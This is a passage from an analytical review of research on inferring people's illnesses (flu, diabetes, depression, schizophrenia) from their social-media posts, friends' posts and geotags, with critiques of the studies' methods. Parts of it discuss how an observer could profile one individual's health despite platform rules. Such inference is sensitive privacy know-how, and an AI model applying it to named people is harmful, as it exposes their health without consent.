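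Many of the other 24 tweets may describe illnesses that no survey recorded, because volunteers didn't have to return a survey every week. At the paper's average of 35 tweets a week, the 51,141 tweets represent about 1,460 weeks of tweeting, and the 343 weekly surveys could cover at most a quarter of those weeks. Posting about a minor illness was clearly uncommon in this group, but the figure of two tweets probably makes it look rarer than it was.

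### How the classifiers worked

The main test used people's tweets from the week before a survey to predict whether they would report symptoms in that survey. The researchers chose a week because colds and flu usually take one to four days to incubate. They built one classifier from tweet content and another from posting behavior.

To measure content, they used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They set it to find 100 of these groups, called topics, and it represented each tweet as a mixture of them. The researchers then averaged the mixtures over each week, so a week of tweets became a list of 100 numbers, each giving one topic's average share.

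The behavior classifier used how often a person tweeted, retweeted and mentioned other users. The researchers measured each against that person's own average, so our student would have a strongly negative score for tweet frequency in her flu week. This tests her case much better than the monthly totals of 2014 did.

From each volunteer they randomly picked one survey with symptoms and one without, so that frequent respondents would not dominate the data and a program that always answered "healthy" would be right only half the time. They trained classifiers on 73 people and tested them on the other 8, using 100 random splits. Because they split by person, a classifier could not learn a test subject's habits during training.

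### Scores close to guessing

The content classifier had an average AUC of 0.51 and the behavior classifier 0.53. Suppose that 1 percent of people are ill, and the behavior classifier is used to flag the 10 percent of accounts with the highest scores. If the scores follow bell curves, this would catch about 12 percent of the ill people, and precision would be 1.2 percent, compared with 1 percent for accounts picked at random.

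Daughton and colleagues describe the 0.53 as statistically significant, but their test treated the 100 splits as independent, even though they all reused the same 81 people. By the same test, the content classifier was significantly worse than chance at predicting sore throats, coughs, chills, runny noses and leg pain. It's hard to see why predictions based on tweets would be worse than chance. More likely, the test makes chance results look significant, in which case the 0.53 could be chance too.

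The paper also gives two different AUCs for the behavior classifier, 0.53 in the abstract and text and 0.30 in the results table. An AUC of 0.30 would mean that the classifier usually ranked ill weeks below healthy ones. Reversing its output would then give 0.70, which is better than the posting-rate method achieved in 2014. The 0.53 is probably correct, because the discussion section describes the effect as slight, but confirming it would require the original data.

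The one hint of a stronger signal came from an exploratory analysis of how often people tweeted in the days around a survey. For people with five or more symptoms, the difference in tweeting came close to statistical significance on some days. With so many days and symptoms to compare, a few such results are expected by chance, but it would make sense for people to change their habits more when they are sicker.

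### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Bodnar and colleagues | Daughton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who counted as ill | Clinic patients diagnosed with influenza | Volunteers reporting any symptom |
| Participants | Mostly students aged 18 to 22 | Average age 41 |
| Period examined | Calendar month | Week before a survey |
| Contacts' posts | Yes | No |
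| Self-disclosure | 17 of 35 ill users | 2 tweets near a survey with symptoms |
| Best AUC from the person's own words | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| AUC from posting behavior | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The two results for posting behavior may not conflict. With samples this small, each AUC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.1, so 0.62 and 0.53 could both reflect the same weak signal. Studies with richer data have also found weak signals. *Are you getting sick?* (Barlacchi, Perentis and colleagues, 2017) used the phone locations of 29 people in Italy to predict their symptoms two days ahead, and reached an AUC of 0.57. In the Icelandic phone records, the clearest change was in the length of calls on the day after diagnosis. Vigfusson and colleagues found a maximum gap of 0.155 between the distributions for patients and controls, so no cutoff on call length could flag patients at a rate more than 15.5 percentage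 points above the rate for controls.

The gap between 0.85 and 0.51 for the person's own words is far too large to be due to chance. Differences in severity could explain much of it. People who go to a clinic are usually sicker than people who tick "headache" on a survey, and a diagnosis gives them something to post about. Of the 30 GoViral volunteers who sent in samples in the first season and answered a follow-up survey, 26 had not sought medical care.

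Who took part could also matter. The researchers compared the volunteers with 118 random Twitter users, and a classifier could tell the two groups apart by topic with an AUC of 0.67. The volunteers tweeted more about genetics, cancer research and science conferences. Some of this difference is just language, since the random users' typical topics included Spanish and Hindi words. But the volunteers also seem to have written little about how they felt. The search for more than 50 words, including "feel" and "head", matched under 1 percent of their tweets. In the 2014 data, just seven words, such as "sick" and "cold", were nearly as common. If students narrate their daily lives and these volunteers shared science news, an illness would show up more in the students' tweets.

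The difference in search methods probably explains less. The 2014 researchers read every tweet from the illness months, while the 2020 researchers read only tweets that matched a keyword. They would have missed a tweet like "day three of toast and daytime TV". But "sick" and "flu" were common enough in the students' tweets from those months that a keyword search would have found many of their disclosures.

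The shorter period should have favored the 2020 study, but that period ended when the person returned the survey, so someone who fell ill the day before would have contributed mostly healthy days. The period could also have missed a delayed change like the one in the Icelandic phone records.

The missing network data can't explain the gap either, since both text scores came from the person's own tweets. But without that data, the 2020 study provides no evidence about the network signal or about whether combining signals helps. The studies may also disagree because data leakage inflated the 2014 scores.

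### What the null result can rule out

With a rough margin of error, the true AUC of the 2020 content classifier is between 0.42 and 0.60. So, in people like those studied, these 100 topics do not reveal minor symptoms well enough to be of practical use.

The study is much less informative about influenza, because most people with symptoms don't have it. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the "ill" surveys come from people with influenza, and that the other illnesses leave no trace in tweets. A classifier that detects influenza would then score

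$$\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} = f \times \text{AUC}_{\text{flu}} + (1 - f) \times 0.5$$

In GoViral's first season, 8 of the 71 sets of samples contained influenza. If we therefore assume $f$ is 0.11, a classifier with an AUC of 0.85 for influenza would score only 0.54 in this test, and a perfect one about 0.56. Both scores are within the margin of error of the study's result. The true share may have been higher in 2016–17, but it would have to be much higher for this test to reveal a good influenza detector. The swabs could have addressed this problem if enough of the 81 people had tested positive.

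Topic averages are also a crude measure of what people write. If a volunteer posts 35 tweets in a week and one of them is "haven't left my bed since Tuesday", that tweet makes up less than 3 percent of the average. The topic model grouped "flu" and "pain" with "cancer", "research" and "vaccine", so the classifier would have had trouble distinguishing a sick person from someone sharing an article about medicine. People and today's language models can easily tell the two apart.

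A better reader could therefore find more in the same tweets, but how much more depends on what the volunteers wrote. The researchers had already read the tweets with obvious keywords and found only two disclosures at the right time. Any further evidence would have to be in remarks about staying in bed or canceling plans, among the roughly 50,000 tweets they did not read. Nobody has checked how many such remarks there are. For someone like our student, whose posts contained none, better reading would add very little.

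### Studies since 2020

No later study appears to have tested against independent diagnoses whether a person's social-media posts reveal influenza or COVID-19. The pandemic prompted much research on health posts, but that research relied on people who wrote about their illness.

Klein, Kunatharaju and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Identifying Self-Reports of COVID-19 Diagnosis on Twitter*, trained a classifier to recognize tweets in which people report their own diagnosis. It achieved 96 percent precision and 91 percent recall, and identified 181,521 such users. These scores show how well software can recognize a stated illness, but the recall is a share of the tweets that disclosed a diagnosis, not of the people who had COVID-19. *Monitoring Covid-19 on social media using a novel triage and diagnosis approach* (2021) describes a system that "diagnoses" people from posts about their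 symptoms. Its developers intended it for population estimates, not decisions about individuals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Influenza Surveillance Using DeepSeek-Augmented BERT Classification on Chinese Social Media*, used a language model to help sort posts, also to track illness across a population, in this case influenza.

*Dynamics of social media behavior before and after SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2023) is the closest thing to a larger test of the anomaly signal. Durazzi, Pichard and colleagues compared the tweets of 12,121 people in the twelve weeks before and after each announced a positive COVID-19 test. Posting fell for 23 percent of them, rose for 35 percent and did not change significantly for the rest. Treating silence as a sign of infection would have missed most of these people.

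This comparison is a limited test of whether people post less when they are ill. One quiet week could go unnoticed in a twelve-week period, and the researchers included only people who had posted at least 30 tweets in each period, which excluded anyone who stopped posting for most of it. Everyone in the sample had also chosen to announce the infection, and replies to the announcement may have led some of them to post more.

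## Friends and shared places: predicting illness from other people's posts

The 2020 study did not collect posts by its volunteers' contacts, so it left open how much other people's posts can reveal. Sometimes such posts state the illness. If our student's roommate tweets "making soup for my roommate, she has the flu", anyone who knows the two live together can tell that the student is ill. *A Scalable Framework to Detect Personal Health Mentions on Twitter* (Yin, Fabbri and colleagues, 2015) found that how often this happens depends on the condition. Of 100 tweets about insomnia, 69 disclosed the author's own and one disclosed somebody else's. Of 100 about Down syndrome, one was about the author and 21 were about another person. Tweets about leukemia, Alzheimer's disease and miscarriage also concerned other people more often than the author.

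Replies can also reveal an illness, as when three friends tell the student to feel better soon. *Recipient Profiling* (2024) proposes the more general task of predicting a person's traits from the messages they receive.

It is harder to infer her illness from other people's posts that don't mention her. Suppose two of her friends complain of fevers on Monday, and she spends that evening in the same building as a third person who is coughing. An observer might now think she is more likely to be ill by Thursday. Three researchers at the University of Rochester tested this kind of inference on New Yorkers.

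### Finding sick tweets in New York

For *Predicting Disease Transmission from Geo-Tagged Micro-Blog Data*, Sadilek, Kautz and Silenzio (2012) collected nearly 16 million public tweets from the New York area over one month. They focused on the 6,237 users who had each posted more than 100 GPS-tagged tweets that month, about 1 percent of the users in the data.

They trained a text classifier to recognize tweets whose author seemed to have an infectious illness. It learned to count "headache" and "flu" as evidence of illness, and "sick of" and "bieber fever" as evidence against it. It flagged 2,047 of the 2.5 million geotagged tweets from these users, or about one in 1,200.

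The researchers reported 98 percent precision and 97 percent recall for this classifier on 700,000 test tweets, but people had labeled only 5,128 tweets. Nearly all the test labels must therefore have come from software, most likely the two earlier classifiers used to label the training data. If so, the scores mainly measure how closely the final classifier agreed with the earlier ones.

A "sick" tweet could also be about something other than flu. Examples in a companion paper, *Modeling Spread of Disease from Social Interactions*, include stomach pain, nausea and six sneezes in a row. The collection began on May 18, 2010, after the usual flu season but during New York's pollen season, so some of the sneezing people may have had hay fever. The daily number of sick users correlated with Google Flu Trends at 0.73, but according to the companion paper, the two series overlapped only from May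 18 to 23.

A later Rochester study, *Towards Understanding Global Spread of Disease from Everyday Interpersonal Interactions* (Brennan, Sadilek and Kautz, 2013), did cover a flu season. It applied the same kind of classifier to tweets from October 2012 to January 2013, and its index had a correlation of 0.80 with the CDC's figures. The study used the index to predict flu levels in cities from the number of sick travelers flying in, and did not try to diagnose individuals.

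### From encounters to a prediction

In the 2012 study, Sadilek and colleagues counted two people as co-located if both tweeted from the same 100-by-100-meter square within 12 hours of each other. They chose a long window because people can also infect each other indirectly, for example through a doorknob. They counted two people as friends if each followed the other, and counted a person as ill for up to four days after a sick tweet.

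For each user and each day, they computed 25 inputs. One was the day of the week. The other 24 were three counts for that day and each of the seven days before it: encounters with sick people, different sick people encountered, and sick friends.

They fed these into a conditional random field, a model that labels a whole sequence at once instead of judging each item separately. Here the sequence is a user's month, and each day's label is "healthy" or "sick". The model gives every possible sequence of labels a probability:

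$$P(h_1, \dots, h_n \mid o) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left[a(h_t, o_t) + b(h_{t-1}, h_t)\right]\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the label for day $t$ and $o_t$ is that day's 25 inputs. The term $a$ measures how well the label fits the inputs, and $b$ measures how plausible the label is given the previous day's label. Training sets both. People who are ill on Tuesday are usually still ill on Wednesday, so a sequence that alternates between sick and healthy gets a low score. If our student had several sick contacts on Monday and none on Wednesday, the model could still label her sick on Wednesday and Thursday.

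The researchers tested the model on one user at a time and treated everyone else's health as known. The inputs did not include what the user wrote, but the researchers needed her geotags to work out whom she had met. The best version, which used both friends and encounters, had a precision of 94 percent, a recall of 18 percent and an AUC of 0.85. It also predicted more than 10 percent of cases a week ahead with 90 percent confidence.

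Friends alone were a much weaker signal. In the companion paper, having more than five sick friends tripled a person's risk of becoming ill the next day. With $n$ sick friends, the fitted risk was

$$0.003 \times e^{0.413n}$$

which gives about 3.6 percent for six friends. An observer who flagged everybody with six sick friends would therefore be wrong about 96 percent of them.

The high precision probably comes from encounters. The companion paper shows the risk of illness approaching 100% as a person nears 120 encounters with sick people in a day. But the users in the study posted only about 66 sick tweets a day across the whole region. To get near 120 encounters, someone would almost have to tweet all day from the same place as the same few sick people, so the easiest cases to predict were probably couples, roommates or coworkers. Two accounts run by one person would create the same pattern,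 and neither paper mentions checking for them.

Better contact data suggests that casual encounters could not produce such high precision. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023), in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*, used data from a British phone app that measured how long and how closely people were near someone with confirmed COVID-19. The chance that a contact caught the virus and reported a positive test initially rose by about 1.1 percentage points per hour of exposure. The best predictions had an AUC of 0.73. This isn't directly comparable with 0.85, because everyone analyzed had been exposed, and predicting who will fall ill is harder in such a group than in the general population. Still, an hour near a confirmed case is far stronger evidence of infection than a tweet from the same Manhattan block eleven hours later.

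### A model of who will tweet about being ill

The main limitation of the New York study is that it counted a person as ill only if the classifier flagged one of their own tweets, so every case in the data was a self-disclosure. The study would have counted our student as healthy all month, and a correct prediction that she was ill as a false alarm.

The 94 percent is therefore the share of flagged days on which the user had recently tweeted about feeling ill. Sadilek and colleagues also inferred from the low recall that about 80 percent of infections occur without any evidence in social media that their inputs could capture. That figure describes people who tweeted about being ill but whose illness could not be predicted from their friends and encounters. It is not the share of ill people who keep quiet, because neither figure includes illnesses that nobody tweeted about.

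Whether the model would work on people who don't post about being ill depends on what it learned. A virus infects people whether or not they post about it, so if the model learned how illness spreads, its warnings should also apply to our student. Some of its apparent false alarms might have been correct, because the person was ill but never said so online. But people who complain online about headaches may also have friends who do the same. If the model learned that pattern, it would be of little use for finding someone who never complains.

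To tell these apart, researchers would need clinic records or laboratory tests for people who posted nothing about their health. The 2014 study had such records, but no separate score for patients who hadn't posted about their health.

### Contagion and similarity

Friends' illnesses can be related for different reasons. In contagion, one person infects another. In homophily, people who already share habits or traits become friends. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both were recently injured, and then both gain weight because of their injuries. Neither student's weight gain caused the other's, although it can look that way. Friends also share surroundings, so they may get food poisoning from the same dinner or sneeze at the same pollen.

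Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that researchers generally can't separate contagion from similarity by observing a network unless they make strong assumptions. Someone may not need that distinction to predict an illness, but it affects which conditions an observer could infer and whether they could tell when the person was ill.

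Friends' illnesses could reveal that a person has a short infectious illness such as flu, COVID-19 or a stomach bug. Because these spread within days, a cluster of sick friends also suggests when the person was ill. There is good evidence that friendships carry information about real influenza. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, followed 744 Harvard students through the flu outbreak of late 2009, using diagnoses by the university's medical staff. Some students were chosen at random, and others were friends they had named. People named as friends tend to be better connected, and the outbreak reached them 13.9 days earlier on average than the random group. However, this difference between groups doesn't show which students were ill in a given week.

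Similarity between friends could expose lasting traits and the conditions that go with them. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) tested whether a social network could infer the sexual orientation of people who had never joined it, using the contact lists of people who had. Similarly, if a woman's friends all post about smoking, their posts are some evidence that she smokes too, even if she doesn't mention it, and so has a higher risk of lung disease. But the posts wouldn't reveal whether she had the disease or when it began.

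Sadilek and colleagues suggested extending their method to depression, which they described as strongly contagious. Shalizi and Thomas's result gives reason for caution about that description, though similarity between friends might be enough for the prediction to work. Appendicitis or a broken ankle would be much harder to infer through either contagion or similarity, because friends rarely share these conditions.

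### How much friends' writing gives away

*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2019) claims that a person's contacts provide 95 percent of the predictive accuracy possible for that person. The study took 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each mentioned most often, and estimated how well an ideal program could guess the next word each user would write.

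They first estimated the entropy $h$, which measures how uncertain the next word is, in bits. It was about 6.6 for a typical user, equivalent to choosing among $2^{6.6}$, or roughly 97, equally likely words. Fano's inequality converts this into $\Pi$, the highest share of words that any program could guess correctly:

$$h \le H(\Pi) + (1 - \Pi)\log_2(N - 1)$$

Here $N$ is the size of the user's vocabulary, about 5,000 words, and $H(\Pi)$ is the uncertainty about whether a guess is right. The limit averaged about 53 percent when the program had the user's own past tweets. Tweets from eight or nine contacts gave a limit just as high. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of contacts gave 61 percent from contacts alone and 64 percent with the user's own tweets added. The 95 percent is the ratio of 61 to 64.

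Much of this predictability comes from common English phrases and widely discussed news rather than from friendship. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the contacts' tweets with strangers' tweets, the limit was still about 51 percent. Real contacts raised the limit by about ten percentage points.

These results are about predicting the words in people's tweets, not their health. The measure counts every word, and very few concern illness, so a program could reach the limit and still miss every mention of being sick. The limit is also what an ideal program could achieve, not a real program's score. Most importantly, the measure covers only what people will write. Our student wrote nothing about her flu, so even a perfect prediction of her tweets would not mention it.

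Contacts can also reveal where someone goes. Chen, Kelty and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility*, applied the same method to location check-ins. Friends' check-ins could provide up to 94 percent of the predictability in a person's own history, and check-ins from strangers who visited the same places could provide up to 85 percent. But the researchers used the person's own check-ins to identify those strangers, so predicting from strangers works best for someone who has shared her location.

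### What an observer can still collect

Repeating the New York study on the same platform would now be very difficult. In June 2019 Twitter announced that it would remove the option to attach precise coordinates to tweets. In *Changes in Twitter geolocations*, Kruspe, Häberle and colleagues (2021) examined a week of tweets from August 2021 and found that only 6 percent of those with any location attached had coordinates. Many of the tweets with coordinates came from Instagram, where users pick a place that may be far from where they are. People can still tag a place on Twitter, but most tag a whole city, which reveals almost nothing about whom they met.

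The data also costs more. A public-health researcher whose team had collected more than 80 million observations over a decade described in Fortune (2023) the damage from losing free access. X, formerly Twitter, later charged $200 or $5,000 a month for its main plans. Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026) reports that pay-per-use pricing replaced these plans in 2026. According to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026), free access remains only for apps that serve the public good. X currently caps pay-per-use customers at 3 million posts a month, so collecting the 16 million tweets in the New York study would take more than five months without a larger contract.

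These limits matter much less to someone interested in one person. The latest 3,000 posts from our student and from each of 15 friends total 48,000, less than 2 percent of the monthly cap. Heise's *Usage-based instead of flat rate* also reports that some competing platforms still offer developers free access.

X limits this kind of prediction more through its rules than through its prices. Its *Restricted use cases* prohibits developers from inferring a user's health or profiling individuals, but allows aggregate analysis that stores no personal data. A national flu count could comply, but a model that labels named users as sick would not. The rules would be hard to enforce against someone who reads a few accounts in a browser and copies the posts by hand.

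An observer may not need geotags either. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026), a test of privacy leaks on social media, assumes an observer who can go through all of a person's public posts with image-recognition, map-search and geolocation tools. Such an observer could work out where our student had been from a photo of a recognizable café. To infer her flu, the observer would also need a post about being ill from someone who had been there at about the same time.

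## Hospital records and other conditions: what Facebook language reveals

An observer trying to detect influenza has about a week of posts to work with, but someone with diabetes or depression may post for years while living with it. A lasting condition could therefore be easier to detect, even if each post reveals little. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested this with patients who agreed to share both their Facebook posts and their medical records. In the broadest of these studies, *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, Merchant, Asch and colleagues (2019) tried to predict 21 categories of diagnosis.

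### From posts to 700 numbers

The analysis covered 999 adults who sought care in one urban hospital system and had written at least 500 words on Facebook. They had posted about 20 million words in total, an average of roughly 20,000 each. About three quarters were women, and 71 percent were Black. The researchers used diagnostic codes from the patients' hospital records as the ground truth, grouping the codes into categories and keeping those that applied to at least 30 patients.

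They then described each patient's writing with 700 numbers. Two hundred measured how much the patient wrote about topics that a topic model had found in the posts. The other 500 measured the use of particular words and two-word phrases, which the researchers chose from the 20,000 most frequent by how strongly each was associated with the diagnosis in question. They repeated this selection in every round of tenfold cross-validation, using only the training patients, which avoids a kind of data leakage that may have inflated the 2014 influenza scores.

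For each condition they trained one model on language and another on age, sex and race. A third model combined the two predictions.

### What age, sex and race already predict

The demographic model matters because writing also reveals traits such as age. A classifier that can infer that a patient is 60 and not 20 can predict better than chance whether she has diabetes, without detecting any sign of the illness itself.

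Language predicted all 21 categories better than chance. It beat the demographic model for 10 of them, and adding it to demographics improved the predictions for 18. Merchant and colleagues list these five among the conditions where Facebook posts added most:

| Condition | Patients with it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (women only) | 323 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 49 | 0.74 |
| Anxiety | 122 | 0.66 |
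| Depression | 149 | 0.64 |
| Psychoses | 73 | 0.58 |

The score for psychoses is close to guessing. It is among the largest improvements only because age, sex and race predicted psychoses even less well. The 0.74 for diabetes is more impressive, since body-mass index, a standard risk factor, reached only 0.64 in the same patients. But it is based on 49 cases, so its margin of error is about ±0.08. It is also far from a diagnosis. If the model's scores for individual patients follow bell curves, about 16 of the 100 highest-scoring patients would have diabetes, compared with five in a random 100.

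In some other studies, demographics could account for much more of the result. *Head versus heart* reports that predictions from Facebook language correlated at 0.31 with people's depression scores. Predictions from age and gender alone reached 0.25, and adding age and gender to the language data raised the correlation only to 0.32.

*Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* (Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues, 2020) used clinically confirmed diagnoses and private Facebook messages, which an outside observer wouldn't have. The classifier separated 79 patients with schizophrenia and related disorders from 70 healthy volunteers with an AUC of 0.76. However, 67 percent of those patients were men, compared with 29 percent of the volunteers, so guessing that every man was a patient and every woman was healthy would have scored 0.69. The researchers found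 no association between sex and language within either group, so the classifier may not have relied on sex. For mood disorders, they reported an AUC of 0.77, which sex can't explain because the share of men was nearly the same among patients and volunteers.

A weak baseline can also make language look more predictive than it is. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Using Social Media Data* (Andy, Guntuku and colleagues, 2021) used the posts of 181 patients to predict whether a standard formula put their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 10 percent or more. Language scored 0.61 in one analysis and 0.69 in another. Age alone scored 0.59, surprisingly low for one of the formula's main inputs.

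### What a marker is

A marker is a word or topic that people with a diagnosis use noticeably more or less than other people do, and it doesn't have to concern illness. Merchant and colleagues found that a topic containing "god", "family" and "pray" was a marker of diabetes. Patients in the quarter who used it most were 15 times as likely to have diabetes as those in the quarter who used it least.

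That ratio is very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to infinity, because hardly anyone in the bottom quarter had diabetes. With 49 cases in the whole study, a 15-fold ratio means the bottom quarter contained at most three. Each quarter had about 250 patients, so at least 80 percent of those who wrote most about God and family did not have diabetes.

The correlation doesn't explain why religious language and diabetes go together. The topic still helped to predict diabetes when the researchers accounted for age, sex and race, although the 15-fold ratio is not adjusted for them. Some patients may turn to faith when they have a chronic illness, or religious patients in this city may share a diet or an income level that raises their risk. Merchant and colleagues caution that the association may be specific to their patients. Religious language would not help to predict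 diabetes in a group where everyone posts about religion or no one does.

### Health talk left in the data

The study can't show whether posts reveal an illness that the patient never mentioned. The researchers analysed every patient's whole post history, going back up to five years, and did not remove posts about health. They grouped all patients with diabetes together, whether they wrote about their insulin or never mentioned the illness. People often announce pregnancy, which had the highest AUC in the table. One marker of alcohol abuse was a topic containing "drink", "drunk" and "bottle", which is close to self-disclosure.

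A later study from the same group, *Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits* (Guntuku, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020), looked at a shorter period, closer to the timescale of influenza. It compared each patient's posts in the 30 days before a hospital visit with that patient's posts from an earlier 30 days. It made the same comparison for a random date, so each patient served as their own control and demographics could not explain the result. A classifier distinguished the change before a visit from the change before a random date with an AUC of 0.64 for 419 emergency patients and 0.70 for 167 patients admitted to the hospital.

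Much of this signal may also have come from people stating that they were ill. The topic that increased most before an admission included the words "doctors", "waiting" and "appointment". The day before an operation, one patient complained about having to go without food, and another wrote of feeling sick enough to go to the emergency room. Many of the admissions were for pregnancy, which patients can anticipate.

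Patients also showed subtler changes before a visit, using less slang and writing less about leisure. A person who never mentioned being ill could show the same changes, but Guntuku and colleagues did not report a separate score for such patients.

### Depression before the diagnosis

A classifier is more useful, and more worrying, if it works before a doctor has recorded the condition. Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*. They drew on the same collection of posts as the study of 21 conditions, so the two studies are not independent. For 114 patients diagnosed with depression, they used only posts written before the diagnosis first appeared in the patient's records. They matched each patient with about five others who had no such diagnosis, and cut off those patients' posts at the same date. The shared cutoff also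 prevents a classifier from using the time of year to tell the groups apart, as it might have in the 2014 influenza study.

Language alone predicted depression with an AUC of 0.69. Demographics alone had an AUC of 0.57, post length and posting frequency together 0.59, and time of day and day of the week 0.54. Adding any of these to language improved the result little. The researchers then compared six-month periods for the 307 patients who had written enough in each. Posts from the six months just before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72, and posts from a period ending three months before it gave 0.62. Only 56 of these patients had depression, so both scores have a margin of error of about ±0.08, but a real signal would be expected to strengthen as the diagnosis approaches.

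The markers of depression included "tears" and "cry", and frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". The topic most strongly associated with depression contained "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". Eichstaedt and colleagues connect this with more frequent emergency department visits by people with depression.

Some patients may have known about their depression for years before the hospital recorded it, and written about it openly. The researchers acknowledge that a code in the records could reflect a history of depression that the patient reported to the hospital. The study therefore shows that language associated with depression can appear in posts before a diagnosis is recorded, which is a weaker claim than saying that posts can reveal depression someone has not disclosed.

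Smith, Crutchley and colleagues (2017), in *Variations in Facebook Posting Patterns Across Validated Patient Health Conditions*, counted the posts of 695 emergency patients over six months. After adjustment for age, sex and race, patients with a history of depression averaged more posts than the others (38 compared with 22). In the 2009 dormitory study, students who felt low made fewer calls and sent fewer texts, so whether people with low mood communicate more or less may depend on the medium or on how long the mood lasts. Smith and colleagues found no reliable difference in posting for diabetes, high blood pressure or any other physical condition they examined.

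### Depression markers in Black and White users

Classifiers trained on one group of people may not work on another. For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half White, with similar ages and genders in the two groups. Everyone completed a standard depression questionnaire. More severe depression was associated with more use of "I" among White participants but not among Black participants.

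When a model was trained on White participants' posts, its predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.39 for other White participants and 0.13 for Black participants. Training on Black participants' posts instead did not improve predictions for Black participants. The correlation was still 0.13 for them, and it was 0.20 for White participants.

This seems to conflict with the hospital study of depression, in which 70 percent of the patients were Black and "I" was a marker. The hospital patients may have been more severely ill, and a diagnosis in a medical record differs from a questionnaire score. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show up in Black people's language, or may show up in features they did not measure. In a published reply, *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argues that the setting may be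 responsible. People who face both racism and stigma about mental illness may save talk about it for private conversations, and newer language models might analyze the posts better than the older one used in the study.

A single score for a mixed population can hide the fact that a classifier is almost useless for some of the people in it.

### Stand-ins for a diagnosis

Few researchers have access to medical records. Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, reviewed 75 studies published between 2013 and 2018 and found only one that took its positive cases from medical diagnostic codes. Others used questionnaires or human judgment, but many relied on online proxies, such as membership of a support forum or a post announcing a diagnosis.

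Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested whether models trained on such stand-ins can recognize real patients. They chose schizophrenia and built three groups of Twitter users:

- 861 followers of an organization that supports people with schizophrenia
- 412 people who had tweeted that they had schizophrenia
- 153 people whose tweets about having schizophrenia had convinced two psychiatrists

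Researchers matched each group with ordinary Twitter users and trained a classifier on word use. They trained another on patients with a clinical diagnosis and healthy volunteers, whose social-media archives they had permission to use. They then tested all four classifiers on 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers they had kept out of training.

| Training group | AUC on its own kind of data | AUC on the 29 people | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
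|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-disclosers | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Self-disclosers checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The last two columns are calculated from the error rates that Ernala and colleagues published. The classifier with the best score on its own data did worst on the patients, and ranked most of them as less likely to be ill than the healthy volunteers. It had learned to rely on phrases such as "mental health", "illness" and "stigma", which caregivers, clinicians and campaigners use but which were rare in the patients' posts. One patient wrote mostly about travel and hobbies, and even the classifier trained on the psychiatrists' selection labeled that person healthy.

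The test has two weaknesses. It included only 29 people, so the AUCs have margins of error of roughly ±0.15 to ±0.25. The platforms also differed, since the stand-in groups came from Twitter while 99 percent of the posts by patients and volunteers came from Facebook. Only the classifier built from patients' posts was trained on similar material. The researchers defended combining the platforms by showing that the patients' Twitter and Facebook language had a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. But by a similar measure, the self-disclosers' tweets also had a similarity of 0.98 to the patients' posts, and the classifier trained on those tweets still failed, so high similarity on such a measure evidently doesn't mean that a classifier trained on one set of posts will work on another.

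A later study avoided the change of platform by labeling the same people for depression in two ways. Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, collected a year of tweets from 1,006 users who had completed questionnaires about depression and eight other aspects of mental health. When the researchers counted people as depressed because their tweets contained certain keywords, the classifier had an AUC of 0.83. When they used the depression questionnaire instead, the AUC fell to 0.57. The keyword score is partly circular, because it measures how well the classifier recognizes the kind of language that defined the label.

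The weak signal that remained was not specific to depression either. A model trained to predict depression severity explained 2.5 percent of the variation in depression scores and 4.1 percent in anxiety scores. An observer using it might learn that someone was somewhat more likely to be struggling, but not whether the problem was depression or something else.

The practice continues despite these findings. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (Shani and Stade, 2025) lists self-declared diagnoses and forum membership among the field's common but poorly validated measures.

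### Duration, daily life and base rate

A longer illness gives an observer more to read. The hospital patients had written about 20,000 words each, while the volunteers in the 2020 symptom study posted about 35 tweets in the relevant week. More text helps, but only to a limited extent. Even among the quarter of users who tweeted most, Kelley and colleagues' depression model explained only about 4 percent of the variation.

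Long duration also makes some inferences harder. As with HIV, an observer has no recent healthy months for comparison, and has to compare a person who has long-standing diabetes to others, who differ in age, income and religion as well as health. The observer also can't tell from a lasting trace when the illness began. The classifiers of Birnbaum and colleagues scored around 0.7 in most three-month periods during the year and a half before a patient's first psychiatric hospitalization. They may have been detecting who was prone to illness, and would have helped little in telling when that person became seriously ill.

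How easily a condition can be inferred from posts may depend more on how much it changes daily life than on how long it lasts. Depression affects mood, sleep and friendships, which people write about even when they don't mention depression. People with high blood pressure may not notice it, and any trace in their posts is more likely to come from their age or habits. Influenza disrupts life more than either, but only for a few days.

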